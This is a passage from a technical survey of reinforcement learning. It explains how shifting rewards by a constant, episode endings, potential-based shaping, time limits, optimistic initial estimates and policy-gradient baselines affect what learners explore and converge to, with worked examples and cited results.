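| −1 | −3.44 | −6.51 | −10 |
| 0, after adding 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, after adding 2 | 3.44 | 6.51 | 10 |

With the original rewards, the learner should hurry to the goal. Adding 1 to every reward makes all policies equally good, and centering would add 1 here because the average reward is −1. If 2 is added instead, the learner should avoid the goal.

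Nothing follows the end of an episode, so the return from then on is exactly zero, and adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change that. A negative reward per step therefore makes going on worse than stopping, and a positive one makes it better. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the aim in such tasks as lasting as long as possible when every step gives the same positive reward, and finishing quickly when every step gives the same negative reward. Dividing the rewards by a positive number would be safe in this gridworld because it keeps their signs, but subtracting their mean would not be, because it can change them.

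If reaching the goal gives a positive reward, a per-step reward just above zero is no longer enough to make staying away the better choice. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.99. A learner next to the goal can take the 10 now, or stay away and collect r per step forever, which is worth r/(1 − γ) = 100r. Staying away is better only if r is above 0.1.

If the only reward comes on the last step, its sign has the opposite effect. Discounting shrinks later rewards, whether positive or negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of −1 counts as −0.73 on the fourth step and −0.39 on the tenth, so a learner that can't avoid it does best to delay it. If the final reward is +1, the learner does best to reach it as soon as possible.

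A language model also chooses when to end its answer. When the whole answer counts as a single action, as in the group comparisons described earlier, every episode has one step, so a shift adds c once, whatever the answer's length. Adding a positive c for every token would instead reward longer answers.

### A baseline leaves the changed task as it is

A policy-gradient baseline also removes a reward level, but only after the learner has added up the rewards. It subtracts the same number from the return of every action in a given state, so it can't favor long episodes over short ones or undo a reward shift that has already changed which action is better.

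Take a learner that can finish in one step or go around in a way that takes three. It chooses each with probability one half, and γ is 0.9:

| Reward per step | Return if it finishes | Return if it goes around | Value of the state | Advantage of finishing | Advantage of going around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2.71 | −1.855 | +0.855 | −0.855 |
| +1 | +1 | +2.71 | +1.855 | −0.855 | +0.855 |

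The critic is exactly right in both rows. It has adjusted fully to the higher reward level, yet the update now makes the learner less likely to finish. In the three-step episode in the section on baselines, a correct critic removed a shift of −20 from the policy update because the episode length was fixed. Here the length can vary, and the baseline only reduces the noise in an estimate of the wrong gradient.

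### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise have to find the goal by chance. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around the starting point.

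The same thing happens in a row of states where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal at the far end gives +100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives +2 and a step back still gives −1. Each round trip between two states then totals +1, so without discounting the learner can do better by never reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues traced failures of this kind to extra rewards that are not differences in potential. If the potential rises by 3 from each state to the next, the extra reward is +3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back. A round trip then totals −2, the same as without the extra rewards.

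For an episode that visits the states s₀ to s_T, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, the potentials between the first and last states cancel. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, single steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some task, so a designer who uses one needs to know something about the task in advance.

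In an endless task with γ below 1, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. In a task with episodes, the term remains and depends on where and when the episode ended. The usual remedy, proposed by Marek Grześ, is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses potentials to measure how close a state is to the goal, relies on the same condition.

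A constant shift of c breaks this condition because it acts like a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Müller and Kudenko point out that *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration*, which studied such shifts, leaves the condition out. If the designer sets the terminal potential to zero, the last step adds c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This larger amount is the discounted total the shift would have added from that step on if the task had gone on forever.

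For the gridworld with c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the reward is then +1 on every step except the last, where it is −1 + 20 = 19. The returns are 16.56 for the direct route, 13.49 for the detour and 10 for never arriving. Each is 20 higher than with the original rewards, so the direct route is again the best.

A practical drawback of the correction is that the large final reward goes to every terminal state, good or bad. Müller and Kudenko warn that early in training this may draw the learner toward any ending it has found, or away from all endings if the reward is negative. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops the requirement that terminal potentials be zero. When only the goal is rewarded, that requirement gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, however close they came. The paper accepts a possible change in the best policy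 in exchange for faster learning. The next section covers initial value estimates, which affect a learner much as shaping does, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

### Imitation with rewards of one sign

In adversarial imitation learning, the rewards come from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's. If D is the probability it assigns to an action being the expert's, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so both give higher rewards to more expert-like actions. But the choice between them can decide whether the learner succeeds, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

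In the paper's smallest example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner might go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator between these two paths gives rewards of about 0.30 for each move from 1 to 2, 0.48 for entering the goal and 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 0.77 for the expert's path and 1.06 for the path with the loop. The learner therefore does better by looping, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert never does.

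*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same survival bias in a case where an ideal discriminator gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and zero for anything else. The learner can still move around the environment collecting rewards without completing the task.

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a learner on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, using an untrained discriminator. The discriminator gave D = 0.5 for every action, so every step earned the same positive reward. Because falling ended the episode, the learner could earn more only by staying up longer. The learner reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Under log D, every step would have earned the same negative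 reward, and the best policy would have been to fall over at once.

A bias toward survival helps in Hopper but hurts when the learner has to finish a task. In two tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push it next to another as quickly as possible. The learner with positive rewards failed completely at both, despite having 600 human demonstrations.

Allowing both signs isn't enough to fix this. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but most rewards are negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert. Learners often responded by ending the episode early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

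The repair was to stop assuming that the end is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues added an artificial state that the learner enters after the end of an episode and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, r_end. The final step is then worth

$$r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the expert's episodes typically end at the goal, the discriminator gives the artificial state a high reward because it looks expert-like. Adding a constant c to all the discriminator's rewards, including r_end, now raises every return by c/(1 − γ), as in an endless task. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly from the same kind of demonstrations. Computing the artificial state's value directly from the formula was much less stable than letting the critic learn it step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes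 that the method turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around each environment.

### Time limits that are not endings

Researchers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one, so that the learner sees more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that treating such a timeout as a real ending was a common mistake. It sets the critic's target for the last step to r, but the target should be r + γV(s′) because the task would have continued from s′.

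The size of the error depends on the reward level. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, every state is worth 100, but the target at a timeout is only 1. If every step gives a reward of −1, the target is −1 instead of −100, so running out of time looks much better than continuing. In a task whose values are near zero, the same mistake matters much less.

When a task has no real time limit, the remedy is to keep using the critic's estimate of the next state when an episode times out. PPO trained this way on Hopper episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues also tested Q-learning on a gridworld with a penalty of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When timeouts counted as endings, learning deteriorated quickly with larger stores of past experience. They attribute this to timeouts happening in different places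 as the policy changes, which makes old data misleading. With the corrected targets, learning was much faster and the size of the store had almost no effect.

If the time limit is part of the task, the zero at the end is correct, but the learner needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise the same state has different values at different times, and the critic can only learn an average. Pardo and colleagues gave PPO this input, and on Hopper it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, since a fall after the last step doesn't reduce its reward. Without the input and without discounting, PPO sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

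In a small grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other 20, a Q-learning agent's behavior depended on how it handled the time limit. Each move gave a reward of −1, standing still gave 0, and episodes stopped after three steps. When the agent treated timeouts as endings, with no reward to follow, and could not see the clock, it always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not reach it in time. When it could see the clock, it went to the nearer goal if there was time and otherwise stood still. When it treated timeouts as interruptions, after which rewards could continue, it always headed for the goal with the reward of 50.

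## Initial value estimates and reward offsets as drivers of exploration

The value of zero after an episode ends is one fixed point on the reward scale. For a learner that estimates values, the initial estimates are another. These estimates stay the same when the designer adds a constant to every reward, and they can determine which actions the learner ever tries.

### Starting too high

Suppose a learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and every estimate starts above any reward the task can give. The first action it tries yields less than its estimate, so that estimate falls. The untried actions now have the highest estimates, so the learner tries them one after another. This method, called *optimistic initialization*, makes the learner explore without choosing actions at random.

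A standard textbook test of the idea uses 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with one state and ten actions. The actions' average rewards are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards vary around those averages with the same standard deviation. One learner starts all its estimates at +5, far above the actions' true average rewards, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The other starts its estimates at 0 and picks an action at random 10% of the time. After each reward, both learners move the chosen action's estimate a tenth of the way toward that reward.

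The optimistic learner does worse at first because it spends many steps on poor actions. It almost always tries ten different actions in its first ten steps. On the eleventh, it returns to whichever action gave the largest first reward. This is often the best action, but the second try usually pulls its estimate below the others, so the learner moves on. Later, the optimistic learner overtakes the learner it is compared with, which can't pick the best action more than 91% of the time because it keeps choosing some actions at random.

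The exploration fades because the initial estimate counts for less after every try. Its weight is 35% after ten tries of an action and 12% after twenty. If the learner stored a plain average of its rewards instead, the first try would erase the initial estimate, and optimism would guarantee only one try per action. Optimistic initial estimates are poorly suited to tasks that change, because their effect has faded by the time a neglected action improves, and the learner may never go back to it.

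In policy-gradient learning, a high baseline can have a similar effect, as the next section explains.

### A reward shift as a change in starting estimates

In Q-learning with c added to every reward, the temporal-difference error is r + c + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Now write each estimate as Q = Q̃ + c/(1 − γ) and substitute:

$$r + c + \gamma\left(\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right) - \tilde Q(s,a) - \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a') - \tilde Q(s,a)$$

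The constants cancel because c + γc/(1 − γ) equals c/(1 − γ). So Q̃ changes exactly as in ordinary Q-learning with the original rewards. It also ranks actions in the same order as Q, so the learner makes the same choices. The only difference is the starting point, since Q̃ starts at Q₀ − c/(1 − γ) if Q starts at Q₀.

Adding c to every reward in an endless task has the same effect as lowering every initial value estimate by c/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to raising every initial estimate by 100.

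Take an endless task with one state, where action A pays 0 and action B pays 0.1. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 0.9 and 1. A greedy learner starts both estimates at zero, has a step size of 0.5 and breaks ties in favor of A. A shift of 1 in either direction settles what it learns:

| Rewards of A and B | A's estimate after one try | Second action | Action in the long run | Equivalent start with the original rewards |
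|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −0.9 | −0.5 | B | B | +10 |
| +1 and +1.1 | +0.5 | A | A | −10 |

With the negative rewards, the learner switches between A and B while both estimates fall, and it settles on B once A's estimate has dropped below −9, B's true value. With the positive rewards, A's estimate climbs toward 10 while B's stays at zero. Occasional random choices would slowly correct this. Once A's estimate has reached 10, B needs seven tries to overtake it, which takes about 140 steps if the learner picks at random 10% of the time. The same mechanism helps explain why the behavior of ordinary Q-learning varied so much when Naik and colleagues added different constants, from −8 to 8, to the rewards of their queuing task.

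Adding a constant to every reward is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its initial value estimates. He compared two tabular Q-learners. The first starts from Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. The second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amounts at every step, because the extra Φ in the second learner's estimates adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its temporal-difference error.

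In each state, the second learner's estimates are higher by the same Φ(s) for every action. If the choice of action depends only on the differences between estimates, as it does in softmax and in greedy choice with or without occasional random actions, the two learners therefore choose each action with the same probability.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners have to see the same sequence of samples. This criticism seems too harsh when the estimates are stored in a table. Two learners that choose actions with equal probabilities will produce the same samples if they get the same random draws, so on average neither learns faster.

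Shaping can then speed up a table-based learner only as much as a good choice of starting estimates would. Müller and Kudenko consider the ideal case, in which the designer uses the true optimal values as the potential. Every best action then has a shaped value of zero, and every other action has a lower one. If the estimates start at zero, a best action stays tied with the untried ones, and the learner may go on to try all of those. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the first best action the learner finds rises above the rest, so the learner can stop looking. Starting slightly too low is faster here, but only because the designer already knew the optimal values.

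### What optimism guarantees

When the designer doesn't know the solution in advance, pessimistic initial estimates can make learning extremely slow. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which the learner has to find a goal. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are below the true values, but grows only polynomially if they are above the true values and the environment has no randomness.

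In *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour prove that a purely greedy learner can learn a near-optimal policy in random environments too. They assume that the learner can reach any state from any other and that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R_max, so that no return exceeds V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). Each action's estimate has to start high enough to stay above V_max until the learner has tried the action often enough for luck to average out. If estimates started at V_max itself, a few unlucky tries could make the learner permanently abandon a good action. If the required tries shrink the weight of the initial estimate to one eighth, that estimate has to start at eight times V_max.

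The guarantee holds only with high probability, and the theorem doesn't bound the learning time. Even-Dar and Mansour also analyze a second method that never stops encouraging exploration. It gives each action a bonus that grows whenever the learner passes the action over and returns to zero when the learner takes it. This method converges to the optimal policy itself.

R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2001, applies optimism to a model of the environment. The learner records what each action does and assumes that any action it has tried too few times leads to the maximum reward forever. It then plans with this model. The plan either earns a lot of reward or leads the learner to something unfamiliar, which improves the model. R-max finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement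 and Imitation Learning* (2025) combines this technique with bonuses for actions whose effects are still uncertain.

These guarantees need a known upper limit on the rewards. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes that the theory routinely assumes the designer knows this limit or has scaled the rewards to fit one. The paper's own method also needs only this limit to start optimistically, not the location of the goal or how the states connect. Even-Dar and Mansour's lower limit of zero is a convention, since in an endless task with negative rewards the designer can first add a constant to every reward.

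Too much optimism wastes time, because the learner has to bring every inflated estimate down by trying the action. *RandomizedQ*, a method for tasks with episodes of fixed length, resets some of its estimates to twice the largest return still possible, and its theoretical bound depends on these resets. *ReversedQ* (2026) halves that figure and reports that even this small change greatly affects learning.

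### Shifting rewards in deep Q-learning

Hao Sun and colleagues applied the equivalence to neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration*. New networks usually output values near zero, so lowering all rewards should make a learner try more, and raising them should make it stick to what it knows. Their results mostly fit:

| Task | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, rewarded only for running fast enough | −0.5 | Faster learning |
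| | +0.5 | Slower learning |
| Humanoid | −5 | Final score about 60% higher |
| | +5 | Slower learning and a lower final score |
| MountainCar and four grid mazes | −0.5 | Better than unshifted DQN |
| Hopper and Walker, learning from fixed data | +8 in most cases | Better |
| | Negative | Worse |

HalfCheetah is the cleanest of these tests because its episodes have a fixed length, so the reward shift can't change which policy is best. The same goes for two simulated robot-arm tasks, where the reward is usually −1 until the arm reaches its goal and 0 once it does. Changing these values to 0 and +1 made learning drastically slower, although the difference in reward between success and failure stayed the same. That experiment had only four runs.

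In several of the other tasks, episodes can end early. The car's episode ends when it reaches the flag, so a negative reward per step also favors getting there quickly. In Humanoid, a fall ends the episode, and subtracting 5 from each reward reduces the return lost by falling. That may lead the learner to try riskier movements, so better exploration may not account for the whole 60%.

A curiosity bonus can discourage exploration. Random Network Distillation adds a bonus to the reward in states where a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network, as it does in unfamiliar states. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus is about 1 everywhere. The estimated value of any action the learner tries then rises above the values of untried actions, which stay near zero. On MountainCar and the mazes, DQN with this bonus did worse than DQN without it.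 Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus made it better than plain DQN. Subtracting much more hurt performance again, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the constant.

To avoid choosing a single reward shift, they also propose training three critics on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picking one at random for each episode. This learner beat TD3, the standard method it was built on, in all five simulated bodies they tried.

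Upward reward shifts are meant for learning from a fixed dataset. Such a learner can't test actions that are missing from its data, so it can't correct estimates for them that are too high. Adding a constant to every reward raises the estimates of actions in the data relative to the missing ones. The best constant ranged from +1 on one Hopper dataset to +50 on one Walker dataset. In both tasks a fall ends the episode, and with γ = 0.99 a shift of +8 acts like a penalty of 800 for ending it, so some of the benefit may come from discouraging falls.

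The size of the shift may also matter less than whether it respects the task's symmetry. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) trained networks on deliberately pessimistic values in a task with rotational symmetry. When the pessimism respected that symmetry, performance in new situations stayed close to optimal even with pessimism ten times the largest possible return. When it didn't, performance was never better and got worse as the pessimism increased.

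### Why neural networks lose their optimism

In a table, the estimate for an untried action keeps its initial value until the learner tries that action. A network doesn't store a separate entry for each action, so training on one action can change the estimates for others. Suppose a critic computes the value of each action as a shared number plus a number specific to that action, and starts with 10 for the shared number and 0 for the rest. The learner tries A, gets 0, and trains until its estimate for A is 0. Gradient descent changes both numbers equally, so the shared number falls to 5 and A's own number to −5. The estimate for B also falls from 10 to 5, so B loses half of its initial optimism before the learner has tried it. If the shared part were instead the sum of nine numbers that initially added up to 10, the estimate for B would fall to 1.

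In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) took ten networks whose outputs all started around 3 and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the networks then gave very different predictions, and it was impossible to know in advance which would stay high. The researchers conclude that optimistic initialization does not work with neural networks.

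That conflicts with Sun and colleagues' results, since shifting the reward amounts to changing the last layer's initial bias. The later paper acknowledges that it relies on the values of unfamiliar actions staying near zero, which it calls a mild assumption. Its experiments suggest that enough optimism survives to be useful in some tasks, but they don't show that the same will hold in others.

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to keep the optimism outside the network. They count how often the learner has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and add a bonus to the network's estimate:

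$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

If the largest reward is 1, setting C to 1/(1 − γ) makes every untried action look at least as good as the best possible one, even if the network's estimate is as low as zero. With M = 2, the bonus drops to a quarter after the first try. The learner uses Q⁺ to choose actions and to compute its learning targets, so it is also drawn back to states with untried actions. This method beat simpler forms of optimistic initialization on tasks with rare rewards, but it needs a way to count visits to states that may never repeat exactly, such as video-game screens.

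*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the counts with prediction errors. Several networks are trained to imitate fixed random networks, and the largest error becomes the bonus for an action. Unlike the bonus in Random Network Distillation, this one is used directly when the agent compares actions, so it can favor an action the agent has not yet tried. The paper proves that with enough networks and a large enough multiplier, the initial values are optimistic with high probability.

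All of this can also happen with positive rewards. In the two-action task, if the learner with rewards of 1 and 1.1 starts its estimates at 20 instead of zero, it makes exactly the same choices as the one with rewards of −1 and −0.9. The sign of a reward matters to these learners because designers usually start the estimates near zero.

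## Why updates above and below the baseline act differently

A high baseline can make a policy-gradient learner try new actions, much as optimistic value estimates do for value-based learners. When the reward falls below the baseline, the update makes the sampled action less likely, so the learner tries other actions more often. Almost any reward exceeds a low baseline, so the learner tends to repeat whatever it happened to do.

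The baseline affects which actions the learner samples next, even though it doesn't change the average update. A positive signal makes the same action more likely to be sampled and updated again, while a negative signal makes the other actions more likely. Chung and colleagues call the behavior under a low baseline *committal* and the behavior under a high one *non-committal*.

### Three actions and equally noisy baselines

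Their main example has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner uses the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. With a softmax policy, it only has to change the preference for the sampled action:

$$\Delta\theta_a = \alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

Dividing by π(a) compensates for the learner rarely sampling unlikely actions. On average, each action's preference changes by α(r(a) − b), and the −αb term has no effect on the probabilities because it is the same for every action.

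Chung and colleagues started each run with a poor policy, which chose the best action 0.6% of the time, the second-best 12% and the worst 88%. They calculated the minimum-variance baseline b* at every step, and also tried baselines half a unit above and below it. Those two are equally far from b*, so they give equally noisy updates. With 15 runs for each baseline, the results were:

| Baseline | Result |
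|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | Runs settled quickly, some of them on the second-best action |
| b* | Some runs settled on the wrong action |
| b* + 0.5 | All runs reached the best action |
| The policy's expected reward | All runs headed for the best action, but slowly |

The pattern was the same in a larger set of 40 runs. It was weaker when all three actions started equally likely. In that case, the minimum-variance and expected-reward baselines did very well, but some runs with the low baseline still ended on the wrong action.

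### A learner that gets only positive signals

A second example has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1. The signals are therefore 2 and 1, as if the rewards were 2 and 1 with no baseline. Chung and colleagues ran this learner 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of runs ended on the worse action, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

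Let p be the probability of the better action, set by a parameter θ through the sigmoid function. The natural gradient raises θ by 2α/p after the better action and lowers it by α/(1 − p) after the worse one, so the average change is always +α. Now suppose that α is 0.5 and p starts at one half. If the learner draws the worse action, p falls to 27%. After a second such draw it is 16%, and after a third it is 9%. The probability that the learner draws the worse action every time is

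$$0.5 \times 0.73 \times 0.84 \times 0.91 \times \dots \approx 0.24$$

The product stays above zero because its factors approach 1 quickly. Chung and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any negative baseline, any fixed step size and any starting point. Each draw of the worse action lowers θ by at least α|b|, so p shrinks exponentially during a run of such draws. The average update still raises θ, because a single draw of the better action would raise it enormously, but a stuck learner never draws that action.

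A baseline between the two rewards prevents this, as it does for Williams's rule. But if the baseline is above the best reward, the natural gradient makes every sampled action less likely and the policy never settles, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows. So without a baseline, the natural gradient can lock onto a bad action if all rewards are positive, and it can't settle on a good one if all rewards are negative.

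### Equal variance, opposite behavior

Chung and colleagues analyzed the two-action case for baselines of the form b* + ε. Here b* is 1 − p, and the changes in θ are

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\right)\ \text{after the better action}, \qquad \alpha\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)\ \text{after the worse one}$$

With a step size of 1 and p at one half, three choices of ε give:

| ε | After the better action | After the worse action | Average | Variance |
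|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +5 | −3 | +1 | 16 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +2 | −3 | +5 | +1 | 16 |

With ε = −2, the learner moves toward whichever action it draws. With ε = +2, it moves away from it.

They prove that if ε is below −1, the learner may converge to the worse action. If ε is between −1 and 1, it converges to the better one. If ε is 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any given level, but it may not stay above it. For example, with ε = +2 and p at 99%, each draw of the better action lowers θ by about 1.

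### When the least noisy baseline fails

With three actions, even the minimum-variance baseline, b*, can be too low. If actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 start out equally likely, b* is about 0.57. Drawing the second-best action then gives a signal of +0.13 and makes that action more likely. Its higher probability makes the problem worse, because b* gives little weight to likely actions. Once the second-best action has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, b* has fallen to about 0.50 and the signal has risen to 0.20. Chung and colleagues prove that the learner has a positive probability of choosing the second-best action forever.

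They also prove that any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best action with probability 1, although its variance is larger. A baseline of 0.85, for example, gives signals of +0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every update makes the best action more likely. This shows that lower variance isn't always better, but the method is impractical because a designer would need to know roughly the rewards of the two best actions.

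### How fast a policy commits

Mei and colleagues defined the *committal rate* to measure this behavior. If the learner draws the same action a at every step, the total probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks. The committal rate is κ if this probability shrinks like 1/t^κ after t steps, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

The probability that a learner only ever draws action a is the product of π(a) over all steps. If 1 − π(a) shrinks like 1/t² (a committal rate of 2), that product stays above zero and the learner may never try anything else. If 1 − π(a) shrinks like 1/t (a rate of 1), the product is zero, so the learner is certain to draw another action eventually. Mei and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a learner that never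 updates has a rate of zero.

When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate, and every action, however bad, has some chance of becoming permanent. The plain policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. If the learner could compute exact gradients, the natural gradient would be the better choice, because it would approach the best action exponentially fast, while the plain gradient would approach it only at a rate of 1/t.

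This leads to a trade-off between speed and certainty. Suppose a method commits to the best action and some worse action at the same rate, and never does better by drawing other actions than by drawing the best one every time. Such a method can't both be certain to reach the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. A baseline of 0.85 in the example above avoids the trade-off because it makes the learner commit only to the best action.

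Another remedy is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If one run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs will all fail about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that this chance of failure also explains why PPO, which they describe as based on the natural gradient, can give very different results with different random seeds. That is plausible, but PPO also limits the size of its policy changes and usually has a learned baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

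### Less noise or less aggression

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) asks what happens when the natural gradient uses the policy's expected reward, V, as its baseline. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the signal for an action satisfies

$$r(a) - V \le 1 - \pi(a)$$

The signal therefore shrinks as the action becomes more probable. In the three-action example, when the second-best action has 98% probability, V is 0.696 and the signal is only 0.004, compared with 0.20 under the minimum-variance baseline. The paper shows that using the expected reward as the baseline lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1, and proves that the learner then reaches the best action with probability 1. The proof extends to tasks with many states if the learner can start in any of them and the baseline is the true value function.

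Variance can't explain why the learner can fail permanently without the baseline but not with it. The variance contains the term r(a)²/π(a) without the baseline and (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with it, and both can grow without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. *The Role of Baselines* concludes that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. This argument is convincing for the natural gradient but applies less to the plain gradient, whose variance is bounded and which doesn't lock in permanently even without a baseline.

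A learner that is certain to succeed eventually can still take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The learner initially chose the second-best action with 88% probability and took about 8 million steps to move away from it.

### The plain gradient gets stuck only for a while

The plain policy gradient slows down when one action dominates. In the earlier choice between A, which pays 10, and B, which pays 11, suppose the learner has no baseline, a step size of 1 and θ starting at zero. If it draws A twice, the plain gradient moves θ to −5 and then to −5.07. The natural gradient moves it to −20 and then to −30, where the probability of B is about one in ten trillion.

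Chung and colleagues prove that the plain gradient converges to the better of two actions with any bounded baseline, if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Later proofs go further:

- Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, show that a small constant step size is enough, with any number of actions.
- *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that any constant step size works, however large, as long as no two actions have the same average reward.
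- *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this, under some conditions, to policies that compute their preferences from features of the actions.
- *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a new proof that allows any baseline fixed before the action is drawn.

The strict lock-in result therefore applies to the natural gradient and similarly aggressive methods. The plain gradient can still learn very slowly. When Chung and colleagues repeated the three-action experiment with it, starting from equal probabilities, some of the 40 runs with the low baseline had not reached the best action by the end of training, while all runs with the other baselines had.

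*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a baseline changes the long-run behavior of the plain gradient. When the baseline is the expected reward and each action's reward is fixed, learning reaches a point after which every draw makes the best action more likely. Without a baseline, if any other action has a positive reward, some draws keep lowering the best action's probability, even as it approaches 1.

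### One baseline for easy and hard environments

Liu and colleagues also show how these setbacks can return when a learner does have a critic. Researchers often train one policy on many versions of a task, such as randomly generated game levels, with a critic that can't tell the versions apart. In the example below, the same action is best in an easy and a hard environment, and all three actions are equally likely. The expected reward is 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, so a shared critic predicts 0.55 for both:

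| Environment | Rewards | Signals with a shared baseline | Signals with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | +0.45, +0.35, +0.25 | +0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| Hard | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | −0.15, −0.35, −0.55 | +0.2, 0, −0.2 |

The shared baseline reinforces even the worst action in the easy environment and discourages even the best one in the hard environment. The average update is still correct, and Liu and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the best action, though by a much less direct path.

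Their remedy is to give the critic, but not the policy, a number that identifies the environment, and they tested two designs. On new terrain in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task, the average return rose from 90.7 with a shared critic to 155.6 with one design and 190.4 with the other. Across 16 games in the Procgen collection, scores on new levels rose by 21.2% and 40.8%. We can't attribute all of the gain to the signs of the updates, because giving the critic more information also makes its predictions more accurate in general.

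### Tasks with several states

Chung and colleagues looked for the same effects in a grid of four rooms. The learner starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms have goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room has a goal worth 1. The researchers used the natural gradient with exact action values, and again moved the baseline equal distances above and below its minimum-variance level.

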